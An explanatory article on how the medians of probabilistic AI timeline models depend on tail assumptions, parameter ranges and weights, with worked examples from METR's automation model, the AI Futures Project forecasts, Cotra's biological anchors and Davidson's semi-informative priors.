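# Sensitivity analysis of probabilistic AI timeline models: when the median depends on tails and parameter ranges

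## Timeline models, and how a median can depend on tails and ranges

A timeline model turns assumptions about AI progress into a probability distribution over the date of a milestone, such as the full automation of programming at an AI company. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, covers such models alongside other ways of forecasting advanced AI, including expert surveys, prediction markets and scenario analysis. People usually quote a timeline model's median, which is the date by which the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived in the model. Runs in which the milestone never arrives count towards the total.

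Sensitivity analysis examines how much a result depends on each assumption behind it. Sarma and colleagues ask for transparent sensitivity analyses of the influential timeline models, with scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling. One guess about the far end of one input can move a timeline model's median by decades. The median is thought to need less sensitivity analysis than other statistics, because a few extreme values hardly move it, but this is only partly true for timeline models.

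### What goes in and what comes out

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a very small timeline model. The model estimates when AI will reach the automated coder milestone, the point at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median guesses for the three inputs are that AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast (an "uplift" of 2), that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that the automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to climb from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028.

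How much an error in an input shifts the date depends on the model's equations. With the other inputs unchanged, raising the doubling time from 5 to 10 months moves the date to early 2030. Raising the uplift threshold from 20 to 40 adds only about five months, because the date depends on the threshold's logarithm.

A timeline model's *structure* is its equations, and its *parameters* are the uncertain quantities in them. The modeller assigns each parameter a *prior range*, an interval chosen before running the model. A *hyperparameter* is a number, such as the end of a range or a growth factor, that the modeller sets to fix a distribution or the shape of a curve.

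All of these are visible in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Two equations carry the model:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log E) )

Here S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ its rate of change, L is human labour, C is computation, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. E is the level at which that share reaches one half, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. The product C × S is *effective compute*, which is training computation multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. As f rises, people concentrate on the remaining tasks, so S grows faster, which raises f further.

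The exponents α and ζ govern the returns to labour and computation, β sets how quickly software improvements get harder, and v sets how quickly capability turns into automation. The prior ranges are 0.3 to 1 for β and 1.5 to 4.2 for 1/v. METR describes the assumptions behind its parameters as "basically educated guesses". In the model's equation, the seemingly narrow range for 1/v means that effective compute must grow by between 4.5 and 67 times to lift automation from 50% to 73%.

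When parameters have ranges instead of single values, the modeller runs a Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a random value for each parameter from its distribution, solves the equations, records the date, and repeats this with new draws. The dates from several thousand runs form the forecast, and the middle date in sorted order is the median. Random sampling leaves a little noise in the median. In Lifland and Jurkovic's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Eli Lifland measured the effect of model changes with 5,000 simulations each and warned that the medians were accurate only to within a month or two. That noise is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. In AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a much larger model of the same kind, only some parameter values are based on data, and the rest come from intuition.

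Many recent models measure progress by the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long people take to do the task. A modeller who assumes the horizon keeps doubling must also choose a *doubling factor*, d, the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to that of the one before. Growth is faster than exponential if d is below 1 and slower if d is above 1. Lifland and Jurkovic used time horizons to support *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in that year. Their milestone was the *superhuman coder*, an AI that does the coding work of a company's best engineer 30 times as fast, and that the company can run as 30 copies per human engineer on 5% of its computing budget.

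Forecasters often publish an *all-things-considered forecast*, which is their own final distribution after adjusting the model's output by judgement. In December 2025, Lifland moved the AI Futures Project model's median for the automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Two forecasters can also have similar medians but different tails. In the August 2026 forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070.

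### Why a median looks safe

Suppose a model produces 10,000 dates and a critic discards the latest 500 as absurd. The median of the remaining 9,500 is the date that was at the 47.5th percentile of the original 10,000, so discarding the latest 5% of runs moves the median by 2.5 percentile points.

The change is just as modest in years. If a waiting time has a *lognormal distribution*, one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, and an 80% chance of lying between 3 and 33 years, its median is 9.9 years. Removing the latest 5% of runs lowers the median to 9.4 years, while the mean falls from 15.4 years to 12.3. If the critic instead keeps the late runs but moves them from the year 2100 to the year 5000, the median does not change.

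Expert surveys show the same contrast. An older survey, reposted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked when high-level machine intelligence would become 50% likely, and let respondents pick any year from 2012 to 5000 or tick "never". In one group, the median answer was 2048 and the mean was 2092. For 90% likelihood, the median was 2080 and the mean was 2247. The means were later because answers could be much later than the median but not much earlier.

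When a distribution has a *heavy tail*, meaning that very large values keep a notable probability, its mean may be infinite. Suppose the chance of waiting longer than x years is 5/x for x above 5. The median wait is then 10 years but the mean is infinite, so a forecaster who has to give one number has good reason to give the median.

But the trimming argument shows only that the median does not depend on how late the late runs are, and it still depends on how many there are. Deleting the latest 40% of runs moves the median to the old 30th percentile, which is about 6 years in the lognormal example. The argument also assumes that the tail can be cut off without moving the rest of the distribution. Modellers rarely build distributions that allow this, because the same two or three numbers usually determine both the tail and the middle.

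### Range ends set the middle

These models commonly describe an uncertain quantity by fitting a lognormal to a low value a and a high value b. The distribution of the quantity's logarithm is symmetric, so its median is halfway between log a and log b, and the median of the quantity itself is √(a × b), the geometric mean. Lifland and Jurkovic state this rule for most of the gaps in their forecast, treating a and b as the ends of an 80% interval. Squiggle, a programming language for estimates, fits a 90% interval when the user writes "a to b". Both intervals give the same median but different tails.

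For 3 to 33 years the rule gives a median of √99 ≈ 9.9 years, well below the halfway point of 18. If the modeller decides that 33 years was too confident and raises the upper figure to 330, the median becomes √990 ≈ 31 years, which is √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long. The modeller meant to change only the slowest tenth of cases, but the median also moved by more than two decades. Stretching the upper tail while holding the median at 10 years would require a different distribution or a third number.

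Whether this is a fault depends on whether the modeller estimated the median or the range first. Two of Lifland's estimates in *Timelines Forecast* differ in this respect. For the step from simple to complex codebases, he settled on a median of 3 months and then allowed a factor of 6 either side, giving a range of 0.5 to 18 months. The rule does no harm there because he derived the range from the median.

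To estimate the step to working without outside feedback, he started with three ranges to be multiplied together: 1 to 18 months, a factor of 2 to 10, and a factor of 10% to 50%. He had an AI model, o3-mini, combine them, accepted its answer of 0.8 to 45 months, and derived a median of 6 months from the ends of that interval. If the three ranges are independent lognormals, their medians multiply to 4.2 months, so a different way of combining the same ranges would have lowered the median by almost a third.

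A reader can often check whether a stated median follows the rule by comparing it with √(a × b). Vivarium Research's *Statistics Distributions of Uncertainty*, documentation for health simulations, notes that the two should differ only by rounding if the interval is truly lognormal. The medians for Lifland's gaps pass this check. The professional forecasters who contributed to the same table gave a median of 18.3 months for the feedback step, with a range of 1.7 to 58. The rule would give 9.9 months, so their median does not come from the ends of their range.

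The effect of shifting a parameter's median depends on the model's structure. Lifland's range for the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs ran from 1 month to 1,200 years, with a median of 10 years. Lowering the upper end to 120 years would have cut the median to 3.2 years. Under steady exponential growth, with a doubling every 4.5 months, that difference is 1.7 doublings, or about seven and a half months. The date moves so little because it depends on the logarithm of the required time horizon, whereas a change in a waiting time moves the date by the full amount.

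### Runs that never arrive

Some runs never reach the milestone, either because the modeller gave "never" an explicit probability or because growth stalls short of the threshold. Sometimes one constant in the model's structure determines whether the milestone can be reached. In METR's model, the automated share f approaches 100% but never reaches it, so 99% automation has a median date in 2032 while no run reaches 100%. In the larger AI Futures Model, the corresponding curve for coding levels off at 105% by default, a value METR calls "somewhat arbitrary", so full automation of coding is reachable.

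If a share q of runs never arrives, the median date is the date by which a fraction 0.5/(1 − q) of the *other* runs have arrived. For the waiting time of 3 to 33 years this gives:

| Runs that never arrive | Percentile of the arriving runs that becomes the median | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50th | 9.9 years |
| 10% | 56th | 11.3 years |
| 20% | 62.5th | 13.4 years |
| 30% | 71st | 16.9 years |
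| 40% | 83rd | 24.6 years |
| 45% | 91st | 34.7 years |
| 49% | 98th | 68.5 years |
| 50% or more | none | no finite median |

Each extra percentage point of "never" runs raises the median by more than the one before. Going from 0% to 5% adds less than eight months, and going from 40% to 45% adds ten years. By then the median lies in the upper tail of the arriving runs, the part of the distribution the modeller knows least about. The choice of interval also starts to matter. If 3 to 33 years is a 90% interval instead of an 80% one, the median without any "never" runs is still 9.9 years, but with 40% of them it is 20 years instead of 25.

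Some forecasters avoid the problem by reporting the median only among runs in which the milestone arrives. That median stays at 9.9 years in every row of the table. It estimates when the milestone will come *if* it comes, and readers can easily confuse it with the median over all runs when the label is only "median".

### Sums, products and infinite curves

Running a model once with every parameter set to its median gives the model's exact median if the model is a product of independent lognormals, because the logarithms add and so do their medians. If the model is a sum of them, the run gives a date that is too early. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* mostly uses such midpoint runs for ease of study, but notes that the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians.

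If a timeline has two consecutive steps that each take 3 to 33 years, the medians of the steps add up to 19.9 years. If the steps are independent, the median of the total is higher, at about 23.8 years, because a step can easily run twenty years over its median but cannot finish more than ten years under it. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, which has a median of 9.95 years here. The median of the average is therefore at least 9.95 years, and the median of the total is at least 19.9 years.

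With more independent steps of this kind, the gap widens, and the median total divided by the number of steps rises from 9.9 years towards the mean of 15.4. This makes the median more sensitive to the tail, because the mean depends heavily on it. Raising the upper end of each range from 33 to 330 years multiplies each step's median by 3.2 but its mean by 11, and in a long enough chain the median total grows by about the same factor as the mean.

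The forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic contains a sum of this sort. Six of the gaps that Lifland estimated are lognormal. Their medians add up to about 25 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and their means add up to 68 months. The median of the total falls between those figures, at a point that depends partly on how closely the gaps move together, and Lifland and Jurkovic sampled them with a positive correlation. In the example of two waits, full correlation brings the median back down to 19.9 years and raises the 90th percentile from 59 years to 66. A correlation assumption that few readers will notice can therefore make the median earlier and the tail later.

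Even in a very simple model, how forecasters treat uncertainty can change the date they quote. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) extrapolated the trend in AI "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, to the point where AI can replace a company's human researchers. They got July or September 2027, depending on whether they accounted for parameter uncertainty.

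A curve can also reach infinity in finite time. This happens when each doubling of the time horizon takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, because infinitely many doublings then fit into a few years. Every run on such a curve passes its threshold before the date when the curve reaches infinity, however high the threshold is.

### One parameter at a time, or all together

A one-at-a-time test changes one parameter and keeps the others fixed. Global sensitivity analysis varies all parameters together and attributes the spread of results to each parameter and to their interactions. Formal indices exist for measuring these contributions. Both methods are still used in published work. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), a review of modelling papers across the sciences, counted 21 global and 9 one-at-a-time analyses among 33 computer science papers, and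 5 global and 8 one-at-a-time analyses among 18 economics and finance papers.

METR's note uses an approach between the two. It plots the median year of 99% automation against each parameter in turn, while the other parameters keep varying over their ranges. Higher β and higher 1/v delay the date most, but 1/v has to exceed 3.6 before the median reaches 2036, and a β of 0.9 only brings it to 2034. According to METR, getting past 2036 takes high values of both, a combination that plots of one parameter at a time don't show.

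A one-at-a-time chart can miss the effect of a range's width. If the range for the wait is widened from 3 to 33 years to 1 to 99 years, the median stays at 9.9 years because the product of the endpoints is still 99, so the test shows no effect. With the original range, the median rises to 25 years if 40% of runs never arrive. With both changes, it rises to 56 years.

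## Biological anchors (2020): weights and widths across many orders of magnitude

Ajeya Cotra built the biological anchors model at the funder Open Philanthropy to estimate when someone could afford to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody knows how much computation such training would take, so Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, drew guesses from biology. The lowest and highest guesses differ by a factor of about 10 trillion, and the model also puts some probability on "never".

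The first half of the model is a probability distribution over the computation needed to reach the milestone with 2020 algorithms, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The second half forecasts how much computation will be affordable for the largest training run and how far better algorithms will reduce the requirement. In the model, the milestone arrives when the affordable computation reaches the required amount.

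### Six hypotheses and their weights

For the three hypotheses that carry most of the weight, Cotra assumed a neural network that runs on roughly ten times the computation of a human brain:

Training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the network performs per second of experience, with a median of 10¹⁶ FLOP. P is the network's number of parameters, or adjustable values, and K × P^α is the number of data points it needs. H is the *effective horizon length*, the seconds of experience per data point. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word and might be months for learning a trade. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and split its range into short, medium and long bands, each three orders of magnitude wide.

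| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Neural network, about 32 seconds per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, about 9 hours per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
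| Long horizon | Neural network, about a year per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | not estimated | 10% |

Each hypothesis is a wide distribution. For lifetime and evolution, Cotra multiplied the biological figure by a skewed distribution with a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude. She then ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and lowered the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that companies would already have trained such a valuable system if it needed so little compute. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution, raising its median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, and about 10% of the short-horizon distribution.

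The weights are judgements, and Cotra wrote that they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. In the 10% of cases where no hypothesis holds, she assumed that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century.

### From FLOP to years

In Cotra's forecast, the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and spending then doubles about every 2.5 years until it nears 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, and better algorithms halve the amount required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the hypothesis.

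If all three trends have a doubling time of 2.5 years, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 a year, and an increase of one order of magnitude takes 2.8 years. Once spending reaches its ceiling and grows only with the economy, at about 3% a year, the same increase takes about 4 years. It takes even longer when the price of computation falls more slowly, and Cotra's hardware forecast eventually plateaus.

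With these inputs, the model gives an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts the model's median at 2052. Cotra's own overall median was 2050.

Under the neural-network hypotheses, the required training computation grows almost as the square of the brain's estimated computation, because a network that does more computation also has more parameters and needs more data. If the brain needs a tenth of the computation that Cotra assumed, the requirement falls by nearly two orders of magnitude. A fall of that size across all the hypotheses would make the median about eight years earlier.

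### Dropping the lowest and highest anchors

Dropping the lowest or highest anchor works like discarding the earliest or latest runs, so the median moves by half the weight removed, measured in percentiles of the original distribution. Without the lifetime hypothesis, the new median is the old 52.5th percentile. Without the evolution hypothesis, it is the old 45th percentile, and it would be the same if the evolution anchor were at 10⁴⁵ FLOP instead of 10⁴¹.

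This illustration assumes that each hypothesis is a bell curve in the logarithm of FLOP, with the median given above and a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. Each date is the year in which Cotra's forecast reaches the matching percentile. The dates are approximate because this method ignores differences in algorithmic progress between hypotheses.

| Change to the weights | Median requirement, FLOP | Median date |
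|---|---|---|
| None | 10³⁵ | 2052 |
| Lifetime dropped | 2 × 10³⁵ | 2055 |
| Evolution dropped | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2050 |
| "None of these" raised from 10% to 25% | 3 × 10³⁶ | 2064 |
| All neural-network weight on the short horizon | 10³² | 2041 |
| All neural-network weight on the long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2085 |

Dropping either extreme hypothesis moves the date by at most about three years. The widths also have little effect. The hypotheses are already so far apart that raising every standard deviation from 2 to 4 orders of magnitude moves the median requirement by only a third of an order of magnitude.

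The weight on "none of these" has a much larger effect. Cotra thought 25% could be defensible, which delays the median by 12 years. A weight of about 42% would push the median past the end of the century. She also put 80% on the long-horizon hypothesis, or one requiring less compute, being enough, but could see how someone might say a third. With a third, the median would be around 2100 or later. The weights Cotra considered reasonable therefore produce medians that span about half a century.

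The horizon length matters as much, and one hyperparameter can determine it. In one of Cotra's sketches, a model trains on skills with horizons from 1 second to 1 billion seconds. A fraction q of the data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder to the next, and so on. The average horizon is about 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2, a difference of five orders of magnitude.

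The far tail dominates both averages. If the horizons rise in tenfold steps and q is 0.8, only one data point in two million has the longest horizon, yet those points contribute more than half of the average. Forecasters can hardly be confident about a share that small.

### Cotra's own range and her 2022 revision

Cotra also published a conservative and an aggressive version of the model. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probabilities as 2% by 2036 and 60% by 2100 in the conservative version, and 45% and 90% in the aggressive one. The conservative median is 2090, and the aggressive median must come soon after 2036.

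Holden Karnofsky used the model mainly to argue that transformative AI is likely this century, a claim less sensitive to the model's assumptions than the median is. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he noted that essentially all of the model's approaches gave this outcome a high probability. All three of Cotra's versions put the chance above one half by 2100, although their medians span roughly fifty years.

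In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median ten years earlier, to 2040, and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. One reason was that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed, because companies paid less for chips, the chips were better, and developers used them more efficiently. At the rates in the model, this correction explains perhaps four of the ten years.

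Most of the other changes concerned the requirement. Cotra now thought that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, and that task seemed to need a smaller model and shorter horizons than automating science in general. She also gave significant weight to a new anchor, the computation needed to scale a language model to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about 1 second, compared with 32 seconds for the old short-horizon hypothesis.

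Cotra's revised median falls at a sharp bend in her cumulative probability curve. Her probabilities of 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050 imply an average rise of 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and 1 point a year from 2040 to 2050. Lowering the whole curve by 5 points would therefore delay the median by five years, while raising it by 5 points would bring the median forward by just over one year.

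### Other forecasters' inputs

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) made it possible to test the other half of the model. Its 169 participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put the superforecasters' median answers on hardware, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model. About 30 superforecasters had answered each question. The paper left the compute requirement and its weights unchanged because the tournament had not asked about them.

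| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) |
| Halving time of computation's price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the requirement through better algorithms | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

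The median moved to about 2090, the same as in Cotra's conservative version, and the probability by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. Hadshar found that the growth of spending was the biggest cause of the gap, followed by the price of computation. The computation that the largest budget can buy grows tenfold in 4.2 years with Cotra's doubling times and in 9.2 years with the superforecasters'. The superforecasters forecast faster algorithmic progress, but not enough to make up for this slower growth.

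Hadshar also ran the model once with every input at the optimistic end of the forecasters' ranges and once with every input at the pessimistic end. The median was about 2065 in the first case and after 2100 in the second, where the probability by 2100 was only 31%. She treated this range as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval, but it is probably too wide for that, since all the inputs would have to be extreme in the same direction.

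In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters' own median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while the model gave about 35% with their inputs. Their definition of transformative AI was demanding (growth of more than 15% in world output in a year), but Hadshar also thought it unlikely that they would accept the model's assumptions.

By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run already exceeded the $35 million that the tournament's superforecasters expected by the end of 2024. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion for 2025 was still more than ten times Epoch AI's estimate.

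### The dispute over the weights

Critics objected that the anchors were arbitrary, so a weighted average of them had little meaning. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman's review of the draft, mainly criticizes its "ecumenical" approach.

Cotra's mixture treats the six hypotheses as alternatives, one of which is right. Another Bayesian rule treats them as independent estimates of the same quantity and averages them in proportion to their precision. If the hypotheses are bell curves of equal width, this rule gives a median of about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, close to the mixture's. But it shrinks the standard deviation from 4.6 orders of magnitude to 1.2, which leaves almost no chance of very early or very late dates. The mixture seems the better choice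 because the anchors all depend on related guesses about brains, so they aren't six independent measurements.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, replies that the weights hardly matter, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and keeping only the middle one barely changes the estimate. The arithmetic above supports this, since the medium-horizon hypothesis alone has a median requirement within half an order of magnitude of the full mixture's. But the argument works only for someone who agrees with Cotra about where the middle is. A forecaster convinced that long horizons are necessary would have got a date more than thirty years later from the same model.

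The reply also leaves out the probability assigned to "none of these". *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether evolution is a true upper limit, because Cotra counted the computation in animals' brains and was less sure how much computation simulating their environment would take. If it would take a lot, more probability belongs beyond the evolution anchor, where a few extra percentage points delay the median most.

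### Rates without ranges

Cotra's model spreads the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude but uses point estimates for the rates of progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that the final distribution therefore leaves out any uncertainty about those rates. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the same objection and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected.

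Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major component. In her main source, the computation needed to match an older image classifier halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad goal.

Progress was faster than either figure. Astral Codex Ten, using a comparison by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data, reports that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3-fold a year, where Cotra had expected about 1.3-fold. Her forecasts for spending and hardware prices were fairly close. Altogether, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, so it took about one year to grow tenfold instead of nearly two.

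This error matters more than dropping any anchor. The largest training run of 2020, for the language model GPT-3, used about 10²³ FLOP, 12 orders of magnitude below the median requirement of 10³⁵. At 10.7-fold growth a year, closing that gap takes less than 12 years, which gives a date around 2032. The original model assigned a probability of about 8% to 2030 or earlier.

Faster growth also makes the median less sensitive to the weights. If growth stays at 10.7-fold a year, moving all the neural-network weight from the short horizon to the long horizon shifts the median from about 2029 to about 2035. With Cotra's original rates, the same change shifts the median by 44 years.

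## Semi-informative priors (2021): when the prior sets the median

Cotra's model depends on estimates of how much computation advanced AI will need. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), written for the same funder, deliberately leaves out such evidence. Davidson asks what someone should believe about AI timelines if they went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and have since learned only how much effort went into the field and that nobody has succeeded. Success means developing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

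Davidson published probabilities of AGI by 2036 and by 2100 instead of a median. His formulas imply a median, which depends strongly on some assumptions that hardly affect the 2036 probability.

### The update rule

In the basic version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown probability p of producing AGI. The *first-trial probability*, f, is the chance a forecaster in 1956 would have given to the first year producing AGI. The prior over p has mean f and density proportional to (1 − p)^(1/f − 2).

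A year fails with probability 1 − p, so n failures multiply the curve by (1 − p)^n. The new curve has the same form, with 1/f + n in place of 1/f. Its mean is the chance that the next trial succeeds:

P(next trial succeeds) = 1 / (1/f + n)

Davidson calls this the case of one "virtual success", because the prior is equivalent to having already observed 1/f trials, one of which succeeded. With f = 1/2 it becomes Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating an event's probability from its track record alone. He rejects that value for AGI because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years.

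By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures. If f is 1/100, the chance for 2021 is therefore 1/164, the chance for 2022 is 1/165 if 2021 fails, and so on. The chance that several years all fail is 163/164 × 164/165 × ..., where nearly everything cancels. For k more years this leaves:

P(no AGI within k years) = M / (M + k), where M = 1/f − 1 + n

This equals one half when k = M, so M is the median wait.

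| First-trial probability f | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 55% | 65 years |
| 1/10 | 18% | 52% | 73 years |
| 1/50 | 12% | 41% | 113 years |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 33% | 163 years |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 18% | 363 years |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 1,063 years |

Lowering f from 1/100 to 1/1000 takes about 7 percentage points off the chance of AGI by 2036 and adds 900 years to the median. The median is late because the chance of still having no AGI eventually falls only in inverse proportion to time. It's 50% after the median wait of M years, 25% after 3 times M and still 1% after 99 times M, and the mean wait is infinite. Once 1/f is much larger than 64, it makes up most of M, so the median wait is almost proportional to 1/f, which the forecaster chose before looking at any failures.

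Optimistic values of f have much less effect on the median, because the 64 failures count however easy AGI seemed in 1956, and M can't fall below 64. Raising f fivefold, from 1/10 to 1/2, brings the median forward by only eight years. No value of f puts the median before 2084, although lowering f can push it back without limit.

Each further year of failure raises M by one, which moves the median date two years later. With f = 1/300, the median date is 2383 as of the end of 2020 and 2393 after five more years of failure.

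### How fast belief should fall

The number of virtual successes, v, can also vary. The general rule is:

P(next trial succeeds) = 1 / (1/f + n/v)

A low v means that the forecaster isn't confident in f and lowers the estimate quickly as failures accumulate. It also makes the tail heavier, because the chance of having no AGI after a long wait k falls only as 1/k^v. (Some models of software progress have heavy tails for a different reason, a growth exponent near its critical value.)

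To choose v, Davidson considered how a forecaster who starts at f = 1/100 should react to 50 years of failure. The yearly chance would fall to 1/600 with v = 0.1, which he found far too large a change, and to 1/105 with v = 10, which he found too small a change. He settled on a range of 0.5 to 1 for v.

The next table keeps f at 1/300 and the start year at 1956. The probabilities for 2036 match his, and the medians follow from the same distributions.

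| Virtual successes v | AGI by 2036 | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7% | about 2,080 years |
| 0.5 | 3.6% | about 640 years |
| 1 | 4.2% | 363 years |
| 2 | 4.7% | about 275 years |
| 10 | 5.1% | about 220 years |
| Unlimited (p known exactly) | 5.2% | about 208 years |

Davidson concluded that v makes little difference within his preferred range. That is true for 2036, since reducing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of AGI by that year by 0.6 percentage points. But the same change makes the median almost 280 years later. The probability over 16 years depends mostly on the yearly probability today, whereas the median depends on how the yearly probability declines over several centuries, and nobody has any data on that decline.

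### Start years, trials and weights

Someone could argue that people were trying to automate thought long before 1956, or that they weren't trying seriously until computers were powerful enough. With f = 1/300 and v = 1, starting the count in 2000 raises the chance by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% and shortens the median wait to 319 years. Starting in 1650, when philosophers began to describe reasoning as the manipulation of symbols, lowers the chance to 2.3% and lengthens the median wait to 669 years.

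Starting the count in 5000 BC gives a 0.22% chance of AGI by 2036 and a median wait of more than 7,000 years, but this treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 trials. This raises the chance by 2036 to 3.1% and shortens the median wait to 502 years.

The definition of a trial matters more. In one alternative, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Davidson chose the first-trial probability so that a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year would get the same forecast as with yearly trials. The number of published AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year counted as roughly 2.5 yearly trials. This definition raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

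In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run. Because computation was getting cheaper and budgets were growing, many trials would occur by 2036, and the central estimate rose to 15%. Part of that rise came from variants that start counting only once a training run exceeds the computation a human brain performs in two weeks. These variants contain very few failures because training runs had only recently reached that size.

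More trials a year can make the median later. At 11% growth, the years from 1956 to 2020 include about 159 failed trials instead of 64. The chance of AGI by 2036 still almost doubles. But if growth returns to 4.3% after 2036, as in Davidson's longer forecasts, the median wait is about 410 years, compared with 363 for yearly trials.

The median depends even more on the far future if research stops growing. Davidson considered a case where the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. Each trial after that takes longer than the last, because it requires a 1% increase in an ever larger total of research. As of 1956, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 51%, compared with 3% for yearly trials. An assumption about the 22nd century and beyond moves the median from about 300 years to over 10,000, but leaves the chance of AGI by 2036 at 4.2%.

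Davidson combined these variants for his final estimate. The central version gives an initial weight of 30% to each of the three definitions of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights, which lowered them for variants that assigned a high probability to AGI before 2020.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (yearly) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
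| Initial weight on "impossible" | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Even the high version has a median after 2100.

Averaging over values of f affects the chance by 2036 and the median differently. Suppose a forecaster starts with equal weight on f = 1/100 and f = 1/1000, with yearly trials. The failures shift the weights to 39% and 61%, and the chance by 2036 is 4.4%, four-fifths of it from f = 1/100. The median wait is about 525 years because most of the late dates come from f = 1/1000. A forecaster with a single f of 1/300 has almost the same chance by 2036 but a median wait 160 years shorter.

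The weight on "impossible" works like the runs in other timeline models in which AGI never arrives, except that it grows with each failure. If it starts at 20% and f is 1/300, it reaches 23% by 2020. That lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2% and raises the median wait from 363 years to about 680. If f is 1/20, the failures are much more surprising, and the weight on "impossible" climbs to 52%, so there is no finite median. Without the "impossible" option, the same f gives a median wait of 83 years. Davidson took such large updates as a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

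### The input that moved the forecast most

Davidson found that f was both the most important input and the hardest to estimate. His first test changed one input at a time, starting from Laplace's rule:

| Input varied | Range of results for AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| Start year | 7% to 43% |
| Definition of a trial | 14% to 71% |
| Virtual successes (0.5 to 1) | 11% to 20% |
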